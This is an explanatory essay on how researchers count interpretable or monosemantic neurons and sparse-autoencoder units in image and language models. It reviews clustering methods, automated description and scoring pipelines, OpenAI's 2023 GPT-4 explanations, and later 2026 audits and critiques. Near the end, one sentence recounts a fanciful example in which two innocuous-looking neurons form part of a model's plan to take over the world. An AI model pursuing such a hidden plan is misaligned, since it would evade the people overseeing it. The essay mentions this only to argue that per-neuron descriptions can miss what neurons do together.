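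Different automatic judges also disagree. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of splitting a layer of DINOv2 into more coherent units. One of its measures, the C-Score, is a weighted average similarity like the MonoSemanticity Score, but it uses only a unit's top 100 images and the embeddings of the model under study. In another test, three models that can read both images and text compared pairs of units, using nine images per unit, and chose the more coherent unit in each pair.

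| Method | C-Score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| DUNE, their own method | 65 | 67% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52 | 49% |
| Semi-NMF, a matrix factorisation | 51 | 78% |
| PCA, a standard statistical method | 33 | 54% |

DUNE has the highest C-Score of the four, but the judges preferred Semi-NMF. They also preferred PCA to the Matryoshka SAE, though PCA's C-Score is much lower. Some of this disagreement may be due to the difference between nine images and 100. The judges were also allowed to count any shared property, including colour, material and shape, so they could accept a set of images with quite different embeddings.

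### A score without an external encoder

Filus and Pokuciński propose a measure that needs no separate encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score takes its name from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of the features that two things share and the features that only one of them has. It applies to the units of a sparse autoencoder. Each picture is represented by the set of units it activates, where a unit counts as active if its activation is above its average on the training data. For two pictures with sets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

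$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B| + \alpha\,|A\setminus B| + \beta\,|B\setminus A|}$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so the similarity of two pictures is the number of units they share divided by the number of units active in either picture. A unit's score is the average similarity over pairs of pictures that activate it. If two cats each activate four units and share three, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If a cat and a car each activate four and share only the unit being scored, their similarity is 1/7, or 0.14. If two such cats and two cars that are just as similar to each other activate the unit, its score is 0.30.

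The new score agreed well with the MonoSemanticity Score where the encoder's chance level was low. For sparse autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the two scores had a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

Filus and Pokuciński tested which score was more useful by deleting the units that mattered most for recognising a class and measuring the fall in accuracy. For CLIP, the fall after four deletions correlated at 0.86 with a configuration's average Tversky score and at 0.65 with its MonoSemanticity Score. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, the older MonoSemanticity Score had a slightly stronger correlation after four deletions.

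These correlations may be largely due to how many units each autoencoder allows to be active at once, which varied from 10 to 64. Two pictures that activate the same unit share at least that one. If each activates exactly 10 units, their similarity can't be lower than 1/19, or 0.05, but with 64 units the minimum is 1/127, or 0.008. This favors autoencoders with fewer active units. Deleting a few of their units also tends to do more damage, because each carries more of the information. Together, these effects would produce a correlation even if the units were equally monosemantic in every autoencoder.

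The Tversky score also relies on examples of one concept having other things in common. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of a unit for birds' wings. The pictures that activate it will usually contain beaks and feathers too. A unit that responds to the colour red in fire engines, apples and dresses would have one simple meaning, but it would get a low score because its pictures would share few other active units.

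## Sorting a neuron's examples into several named groups

A coherence score can indicate that a neuron's examples are mixed, but not which concepts they contain. Several methods therefore sort the examples into groups, describe each group, and treat each description as one of the neuron's meanings. This produces a list that people can check, such as "cat faces" and "car fronts". Its length depends heavily on how the method forms the groups.

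### Cutting a tree of examples

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues studied a late layer of Inception V3, an image classifier from the same family as InceptionV1. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. They represented each photograph by the activations of all 2,048 neurons in the layer, averaged over the picture, and grouped the photographs by hierarchical clustering.

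Hierarchical clustering starts with each photograph in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and the height of each join is the distance between the two groups merged there. To get a set of groups, the researcher cuts the tree at some height and keeps only the merges below the cut.

Suppose five photographs have one measurement each: 0, 2, 9, 13 and 36. If the distance between two groups is the difference between their averages, the merges are:

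| Merge | Height | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 with 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 with 13 | 4 | 3 |
| The first pair with the second pair | 10 | 2 |
| Those four with 36 | 30 | 1 |

A cut at 5 gives three groups and a cut at 20 gives two. Any cut between 10 and 30 gives the same two groups, which is some reason to prefer them, but the researcher still has to choose.

Neuron 1 in the layer O'Mahony and colleagues studied responds to underwater pictures. A cut between about 14 and 17 splits the pictures into scuba divers and general underwater scenes, such as coral. A cut above 17 keeps them in one group. The researchers normally cut at 15, so by their standard setting the neuron has two meanings. They acknowledge that the two are related, and suggest that concepts may vary continuously inside the network.

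Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top photographs show a net-like pattern. Cutting at a height of 15 gives three groups, but the researchers discard groups with fewer than five photographs, which leaves apples and sports. Neuron 1 also has a count of two, although its groups, divers and coral, have much more in common than apples and sports do. Unlike the counts, the heights at which the last two groups join reflect this difference, at about 17 for neuron 1 and about 28 for neuron 35.

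Even the heights depend partly on how many photographs the researcher collects. O'Mahony and colleagues use Ward linkage, which merges whichever two groups add least to the variation within groups. In the usual version, two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ photographs with centres $c_1$ and $c_2$ join at height

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{2\,n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}\;\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert$$

Doubling the size of both groups without moving their centres multiplies the height of their join by about 1.4. With 200 similar photographs instead of 100, neuron 1's last join would rise from 17 to about 24, so a cut at 20 would give two groups instead of one.

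The method also turns each group into a direction, or "concept vector", by averaging the activations of its photographs. Researchers can then look for other pictures that lie far along that direction. For neuron 35, the pictures found this way showed apples for one direction and sports scenes for the other. In a small test, all eight people could spot a picture that came from another group. This is good evidence that the groups look different, but people could presumably tell a diver from a coral reef too, so it doesn't help decide whether neuron 1 has one meaning or two.

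### Grouping by what reaches the neuron

O'Mahony and colleagues compare photographs on 2,048 numbers, and the neuron's own activation is only one of them. As with the BERT sentences, two photographs can therefore land in different groups because of differences that have no effect on the neuron. Foote avoids this by multiplying each number that enters the neuron by its weight and grouping the products:

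$$e = h \odot w$$

Here $h$ is the list of incoming numbers, $w$ is the list of weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the weights are (1, 1, 0) and three texts give the inputs (3, 0, 5), (3, 0, −5) and (0, 3, 5). All three have a weighted total of 3. By cosine similarity, the raw inputs of the first and third texts are the most alike (0.74), but only because of the last number, which has a weight of zero. After the inputs are multiplied by the weights, the first two texts are identical and the third is at right angles to both.

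In GPT-2 small, this gave tighter groups than the raw inputs. The median distance within a group fell from 0.31 to 0.21, and the median distance between groups rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Foote still had to choose where to cut the tree, and chose 0.5. At that setting, one neuron had six groups, two of which were about numbers of events.

*PURE* (2024) applies a similar idea to image models. For each top picture, it finds which neurons in the layer below contributed to the activation, then groups pictures with similar contributions. This could show whether cats and cars excite the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, through the same earlier neurons. Finding different earlier neurons would not prove that 4e:55 has different meanings, because a network might detect one shape through edges in fur in one picture and through edges in metal in another.

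### Five descriptions from PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), sort text examples and have a language model describe each group. PRISM works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run 512-token excerpts from C4, a large collection of web text, through the model and average the neuron's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of these averages.
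2. **Group.** Embed each excerpt with a separate language model, then sort the embeddings into five groups by k-means. This method places five centres, assigns each excerpt to the nearest, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats.
3. **Describe.** Give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, the 20 most activating excerpts in each group, with the most activating words marked, and ask for a short description of what they share.
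4. **Score.** Have a language model write ten new texts that fit the description, and compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on 1,000 random texts.

The main score in the last step is the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

$A_0$ holds the activations on the random texts and $A_1$ those on the new texts. The score is the share of the 10,000 pairs in which the new text activates the neuron more strongly than the random text does. A useless description should score about 0.5.

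A second score measures how similar the five descriptions are. PRISM embeds them and averages their cosine similarities, so a low score suggests a polysemantic neuron. In a study of eight units, seven people rated how similar the groups' descriptions were, and their ratings mostly agreed with this score. But they rated groups that PRISM had already made, so the study did not test whether five was the right number.

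Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with methods that write one description per neuron. They used 60 neurons from each of two language models:

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Explain, written by GPT-4 | 0.64 | – |
| Transluce-Explain | – | 0.59 |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 |
| MaxAct, from the top five texts | – | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

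(The table omits the paper's MaxAct result for GPT-2 XL, which is identical to its result for another model and is probably a copying mistake.)

The best-of-five scores have an advantage over the single-description scores, because the best of several descriptions tends to score well even if all of them are poor. In a control that shows the size of this advantage, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons five descriptions borrowed from other neurons. The best of the five averaged 0.65, about the same as GPT-Explain's single descriptions. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so its best description usually captures something about the neuron. Its average description is about as good as GPT-Explain's.

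The results for different numbers of groups in GPT-2 XL are more awkward for the idea that a neuron needs several descriptions:

| Groups | Best description | Average description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Much of PRISM's advantage over GPT-Explain may come from how it samples and describes examples, since it scores 0.75 even with only one group. Adding groups raises the best score, partly because there are more attempts to choose from. It also lowers the average, which Kopf and colleagues attribute to coherent patterns breaking into fragments.

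For Llama, the five descriptions of a neuron were often nearly as different from one another as descriptions of different neurons. It's more likely that many of the descriptions are wrong than that Llama's neurons are very polysemantic, because the average description scored 0.52, close to chance.

Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL shows another difficulty. OpenAI had listed it as "possibly monosemantic", while PRISM's descriptions of its groups include:

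| Description, shortened | Average activation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, quantities and time periods | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Personal experiences or opinions | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| "A" or "an" before nouns for events, times, groups and places | 0.75 | 0.99 |

All three descriptions predict high activations, but a sentence like "I spent a week in a small village" fits all of them. Texts written to illustrate one description will often fit the others too, so high scores for all three don't show that the neuron has three meanings. A better test would use texts that fit only one description, such as impersonal sentences with "a" but no quantities or times.

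PRISM's grouping step could also split examples by differences unrelated to the neuron. It embeds whole excerpts, so a neuron that fires on "a" everywhere might get one group for recipes and another for travel writing. The language model could use the marked words to notice what the groups have in common, but it describes each group separately.

### Splitting the description instead of the examples

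*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups statements about a neuron rather than the texts that activate it. It uses several "agents", language models with different instructions. One agent reads the neuron's top examples and writes broad explanations, and another splits these into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment". A program then embeds the conditions, groups similar ones and keeps a representative of each group.

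Another agent revises each representative to better match the neuron's real activations, proposing eight new wordings per round for up to five rounds. A separate model predicts the neuron's activations from each wording, and the wording whose predictions correlate best with the real activations is selected. PRISM scores its descriptions but doesn't use the scores to improve them.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Averaged over the layers, the results were:

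| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Correlation before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Revision improved the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of this gain could come from picking whichever of up to 40 wordings happened to score best, if the same texts were used both to choose the wording and to calculate its final score. Both versions had the same number of descriptions, so the comparison supports revising descriptions but is not evidence that several descriptions work better than one.

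The counts are harder to trust. For one Llama neuron, the final descriptions were the town name "Rolla", names of towns with notable institutions, and names of any populated places. Each category includes the one before it, so a reader could reasonably count one meaning. Another neuron, 8893 in layer 5, started with three explanations, which the agents split into 16 conditions and then reduced to six descriptions. All six are about programming, and some overlap, such as "#" at the start of a Python comment and the first character of a comment line. The original explanation that differed most from the others, about words like "calculate" and "compute", is missing from the final list.

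### How many groups to count

A clustering program can find separate groups in data that have none. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrate this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* with random points from a single bell-shaped cloud. After clustering, standard statistical tests very often indicate a real difference between the groups.

A simpler case shows why. If a researcher draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and splits them at 0, the two halves will average about 0.8 and −0.8. Under a standard test that ignores how the groups arose, the gap should vary by only about 0.2, so a gap of 1.6 counts as overwhelming evidence of two groups. Drawing 100 new numbers doesn't help if the researcher sorts them into the same two groups by value, because the new halves will also differ by about 1.6.

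Gao and colleagues correct for this by calculating how often data with no real difference would produce a gap this large, counting only cases in which the program would have formed the same groups. Their exact calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, which may not suit a network's activations. A rougher option would be to run the same clustering on artificial data with one centre and a similar spread, and check whether the real groups are further apart than the artificial ones.

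Some programs choose the number of groups themselves, but that number still depends on their settings. HDBSCAN, which NeuronScope uses, looks for dense patches of points and leaves scattered points ungrouped. Liu and colleagues set the minimum group size to two, so two similar sentences can count as a meaning.

Bağcı and colleagues also use HDBSCAN in DUNE, which they applied to a layer of DINOv2. DUNE groups a neuron's top examples by the contributions that reach the neuron, much as Foote does. It divides the neuron's weights among several subunits whose outputs add up exactly to the original neuron's output. In the published examples, neurons have between one and eight subunits. With one group of settings, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons, giving an average of about four subunits per neuron. The paper's main comparison uses the same network but has about eight subunits per neuron.

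DUNE includes the control that a claim about several meanings needs. Splitting each neuron's weights at random produced much less coherent subunits, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more units. When the researchers used a single concept to predict each unit's activation on held-out images, the average correlation was 0.34 for the subunits and 0.10 for the original neurons. This is good evidence that the groups reflect something real about how the neurons work, but not that DUNE has found the right number of groups. K-means, with the number of groups fixed in advance, did slightly better on the same prediction test.

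Gaps between groups can also come from the dataset. "Scuba diver" and "coral reef" are separate ImageNet categories, and O'Mahony and colleagues drew 130 photographs from every category. Neuron 1's photographs might therefore form two clumps even if the neuron responds to underwater scenes in general. Researchers could test for this general response with pictures of open water without coral or divers, which should excite the neuron, and pictures of diving equipment on dry land, which should not.

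One useful test of a list of descriptions is whether each added description improves predictions of the neuron's activation on new inputs. For example, "Rolla" should be listed separately from "names of populated places" only if Rolla excites the neuron more than other towns do. PRISM and NeuronScope score each description on its own, so their results don't show whether adding one to the list improves predictions. Even if the descriptions were tested together, the number needed would depend on the candidates available. A neuron for town names needs only one description if the candidates include "names of populated places", but a great many if they are all individual towns.

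## Counting interpretable neurons, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3-32B

In May 2023 OpenAI published a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. By the usual count, these descriptions worked for 1.7% of the neurons. Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, later judged that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. He estimated about 90% for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model. GPT-2 XL did not change between the two counts, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% can only come from a change in how people and programs judged its neurons.

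### How OpenAI scored a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to describe neurons and to test the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain the procedure:

1. **Explain.** Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and show GPT-4 the 20 that activate the neuron most, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.
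2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 only the description and some test texts. It predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the two:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the predicted activation at token $i$, $a_i$ is the real one, and $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are their averages. Predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0, and predictions exactly proportional to them score 1. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that always predicts half the true activation still scores 1.

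Bills and colleagues thought it better to put the predictions in place of the real activations, as Oikarinen and Weng did in their harder test, and to measure how much this disturbs the model's own output:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\;m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu),\;m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The numerator measures how much the model's output changes when the predictions are used, and the denominator measures how much it changes when the neuron is held at its average, $\mu$. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

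The choice of test texts makes a large difference. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain almost no firing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes this score as using five texts with top activations and five random ones.

### What the 1.7% measures

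The figure comes from 5,203 neurons, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes as those for which GPT-4's short explanations captured more than 50% of the variance. A straight-line prediction with correlation $\rho$ captures $\rho^2$ of the variance, so the threshold is a correlation of about 0.71.

The 0.71 threshold is almost certainly a top-and-random correlation. Atkinson and Feucht report that a top-and-random score of 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. That leaves about 4,600 neurons above 0.718, close to the 5,203 above 0.71. Cammarata also says that the 1.7% figure comes from "our most generous measure".

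At a stricter threshold of 0.8, about 1,700 neurons pass, or 0.6%. In its summary of the study, OpenAI writes that these descriptions account for most of each neuron's "top-activating behavior" according to GPT-4, and adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting.

A neuron could fail because it has no short description, because GPT-4 wrote a poor one, or because GPT-4 made poor predictions from a good one. OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's responses to them. So the 1.7% doesn't measure the share of neurons with one meaning.

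Bills and colleagues also started from random directions in layer 10 and gradually adjusted each one to raise its score. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions in that layer well, although the adjustment favoured those it was good at predicting.

### Wrong descriptions with high scores

Huang and colleagues drew 300 descriptions at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

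The neurons fired on 64% of the things that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the things that made the neurons fire. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher scores from GPT-4 didn't do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), though all of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes a correlation hard to detect.

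Huang and colleagues show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the mistake matters only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random texts. If a share $p$ of all texts contain it, the probability is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time. EleutherAI makes the same criticism, using the example of a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "stop" covers every firing, and the score barely penalises it for being too broad.

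The 50% may be a little harsh, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. If they had ignored weak activations, they would have found fewer cases that the description didn't cover. The low precision is harder to excuse, because it means the neuron didn't respond at all to things that fit the description.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. In prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they took a neuron described as responding to years, replaced its activation with the one it has for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that single neurons controlled the answer. This is a demanding test, because a model might represent a year across many neurons. They then trained a small classifier to detect each concept from 16 neurons with similar descriptions, and it scored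 0.73 on a combined measure of precision and coverage. Sixteen randomly chosen neurons scored 0.69, so information about these concepts seems to be widely available in the layer.

### The audits of October 2026

According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. With a sample of that size, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the uncertainty comes mostly from what he counted as one main meaning rather than from the sample size.

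For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata gives a fuller breakdown, which he calls preliminary:

| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

He counts poles because a neuron in a model like Qwen3-32B computes two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, and multiplies them after passing one through a nonlinearity:

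$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}\cdot u$$

If $g$ is 3 and $u$ is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If $u$ is −2, it is about −5.7. A neuron can therefore have strong negative activations as well as strong positive ones, and the two can occur on quite different text. GPT-2 XL's neurons use an older nonlinearity whose output never falls far below zero, so only their positive activations are worth reading.

If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons might do two unrelated things, one when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. Someone counting neurons could call such a neuron polysemantic, even though both of its poles count as successes.

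Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends heavily on how many weak activations he includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Considering only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that they each have one main job, since a neuron with two related jobs would also qualify.

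The choice of threshold rule also matters. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on one token in a sample of 10,000 and stays below 1 on the rest. A threshold at half the maximum keeps only that one token, while a threshold at the 99th percentile keeps 100 tokens, 99 of them with weak activations. The neuron could therefore look coherent under the first rule and like noise under the second.

Cammarata prefers to trust each neuron's natural range over a common standard, while Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, takes nearly the opposite view. Wilam divides each response by the neuron's ordinary spread on a stated kind of text, because a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron whose activation usually varies by tenths but negligible for one that varies by tens. Changing how finely he measured that spread changed which neurons his method picked out. Treating neurons individually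 may well be the better way to understand them, but it makes a percentage hard for another team to reproduce.

A control would also help readers interpret the 90% figure, because annotators in the BERT study found a pattern for 82% of random directions. The control would measure how often the same judges, using the same tools, find one main function in a direction that training didn't give one.

### A neuron that fails one test and passes the other

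The two kinds of count can give different results for the same neuron, even from the same activations. In this invented example, the first five rows are the neuron's top texts, and the last row represents five random texts. To keep the arithmetic short, each text contributes only the token in bold.

| Text | Real activation | Predicted from "the word Wimbledon" | Predicted from "the Wimbledon tennis tournament" |
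|---|---|---|---|
| She won **Wimbledon** at seventeen | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| They queued all night for Centre **Court** | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| The **umpire** called a let | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Rain stopped play at **Wimbledon** | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| A bowl of strawberries and **cream** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Five random texts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose GPT-4 wrote "the word Wimbledon". The correlation over the ten tokens is 0.56, which explains about 32% of the variance, so the neuron fails the 2023 test. A judge applying the 2026 criterion to the same texts would probably pass the neuron, on the grounds that it responds mainly to tennis at Wimbledon and that strawberries and cream, which spectators traditionally eat there, are an offshoot.

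With a better description, the neuron would pass the old test too. Predictions from "the Wimbledon tennis tournament" correlate at 0.85, even though they miss the strawberries entirely. Better descriptions probably explain some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% in GPT-2 XL, since a modern model can write better ones than GPT-4 could in 2023. But a stricter judge might still say that the neuron responds to two concepts, tennis and desserts.

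The 2023 test can also be the more lenient one. For example, a neuron's top texts might all be about Wimbledon, while it also fires less strongly on Bengali tax forms. If one text in 1,000 is such a form, five random texts would almost never include one, and the neuron would pass the 2023 test with a high score. An audit of weaker activations would show that the neuron responds to two unrelated subjects.

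No single adjustment converts one figure into the other, because the counts differ in nearly every respect:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Judge | GPT-4's predictions | Cammarata with AI tools | Cammarata with AI tools |
| To pass | Description captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job |
| Offshoots | Lower the score if the description omits them | Not reported | Allowed if small and related |
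| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

thezvi, in a generally favourable review of the essay, agrees that there was no "apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%". Someone could get much closer to one by running the 2023 procedure again on GPT-2 XL with a current model in place of GPT-4, leaving the threshold alone.

A repeat on models of different sizes would also be useful, because the two projects reached different conclusions about the effect of scale. Bills and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. Cammarata argues that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Both could be right if larger models represent things that GPT-4 couldn't describe in 2023 but that newer models can.

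### The November follow-up

Cammarata reported similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, and left the details to a companion paper. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their main results don't directly check the figure for Qwen3-32B. They also classified neurons mainly by what each one computes, so that their results would depend less on what counts as a single concept.

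For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in a given text and which later ones use its output. They grouped texts with similar connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of the neuron's effect. Neurons with more than one mode usually had only a few, and some neurons were "genuinely polysemantic".

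They also tested whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in a layer into groups ("experts") and runs only a few groups on each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the active groups raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If that holds generally, auditing mainly the strong activations covers most of what the model uses.

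To check this result on other models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed on each token when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models have no separate experts, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, although the number needed was about 20 times greater. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed only 7.8%, so an audit of Gemma 3 would have to examine more of the weaker activations.

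In the follow-up, AI agents wrote the descriptions based on experiments they ran on each neuron, and these descriptions can be very specific. According to its description, neuron 10 in expert 223 of layer 9 fires on the percent sign in "the 1%" when the phrase refers to the richest people, as in the slogans of the Occupy movement. A person who saw only the highlighted tokens would see only percent signs. The description also says that the neuron's output goes to later neurons concerned with social class and shares of wealth.

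Given such a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This is much better than any result from 2023, but the comparison was with random text, which rarely mentions the richest 1%. A description as loose as "articles about inequality" might do almost as well. Passages about 1% milk or the poorest 20% would better test the details of the description, much as the word "Thursday" did for the neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week.

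A judge with high accuracy on a test like this can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 passages, but it would also wrongly flag 4,995 in which the neuron doesn't fire. The real rate of false alarms may be far lower if most of the judge's errors are missed firings.

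Two other tests in the follow-up are more informative about the descriptions. In one, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. For strong activations, the predictions undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the best possible predictions could undo. If removal did 10 units of damage and the best possible predictions would undo 8, these would undo about 5.8. This test resembles the compute-intensive one that Bills and colleagues preferred but seldom ran.

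In the other test, a model used only the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron. This text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong. However, the test provides little evidence about weaker or rarer uses of the neuron, because a description can pass by capturing just one way to activate it strongly.

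### Nanda's objections

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda finds Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

His point about the definition is strong, because the 90% includes poles that "often" have small offshoots, and Cammarata's summary doesn't say how often. A judge who rejected every pole with an offshoot would still pass 81% if a tenth of those poles had one, but only 9% if nine in ten did. The result also depends on who decides whether an offshoot is related. One neuron grew during training from detecting "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one neuron with natural extensions (he calls the process recursive generalization), but someone who saw only the finished neuron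 could reasonably count a string of letters and an activity as two concepts.

Cammarata replies to objections of this kind in the essay. He accepts that the number depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether an idiom and its close equivalent in another language are one job or two, but he doesn't think it matters much. He cut the number from a draft, then restored it because early readers felt lost without it. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters much more. Related things sharing a neuron for a good reason would indeed be less of a problem than an arbitrary mixture. But this defence removes most of the number's value as evidence, because a critic and a supporter could look at the same neurons and report very different percentages.

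He also says that when a neuron seems to do unrelated jobs, the cause is usually a flaw in the tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several such jobs until he noticed that it often fires just before the word "boat". His software had analyzed only the preceding text. This explains that neuron well, but it is risky as a general answer, because a researcher who keeps looking until a mixture makes sense will seldom record one.

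Looking at what a neuron contributes is one way to depend less on a judge's sense of which examples are similar. A neuron adds the same direction to the model's internal state whatever activates it, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

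That result supports Cammarata's general picture under a different criterion. But it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to predict when a neuron will fire, because hackers and evangelists are still two subjects. A description that covers only one will miss half of what activates the neuron.

Nanda's worry about completeness would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks, which together might form part of a plan to take over the world. The example is fanciful, but the reasoning is sound, because correct descriptions of two neurons needn't reveal what they do in combination.

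The follow-up answers this only in part. Tigges and colleagues trace connections, so they look at neurons working together, and the small rise in loss suggests that their method leaves out little on average. But the rise could be concentrated in a few texts. If every text started with the same loss, a 2.9% average rise could mean a 58% rise on one text in 20 and none on the others. Their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. That mode adds very little to the neuron's total effect, but on a text about tornadoes it may be the only reason the neuron fires.

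## Sparse autoencoder features put to the same test

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to escape disputes over mixed neurons. They still have to show that an SAE's units are better than the neurons they replace, and they have mostly done so by judging the inputs that activate each unit. Papers usually call these units "features", although the tests are supposed to determine whether a unit matches anything the network represents.

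### From 512 neurons to 4,096 units

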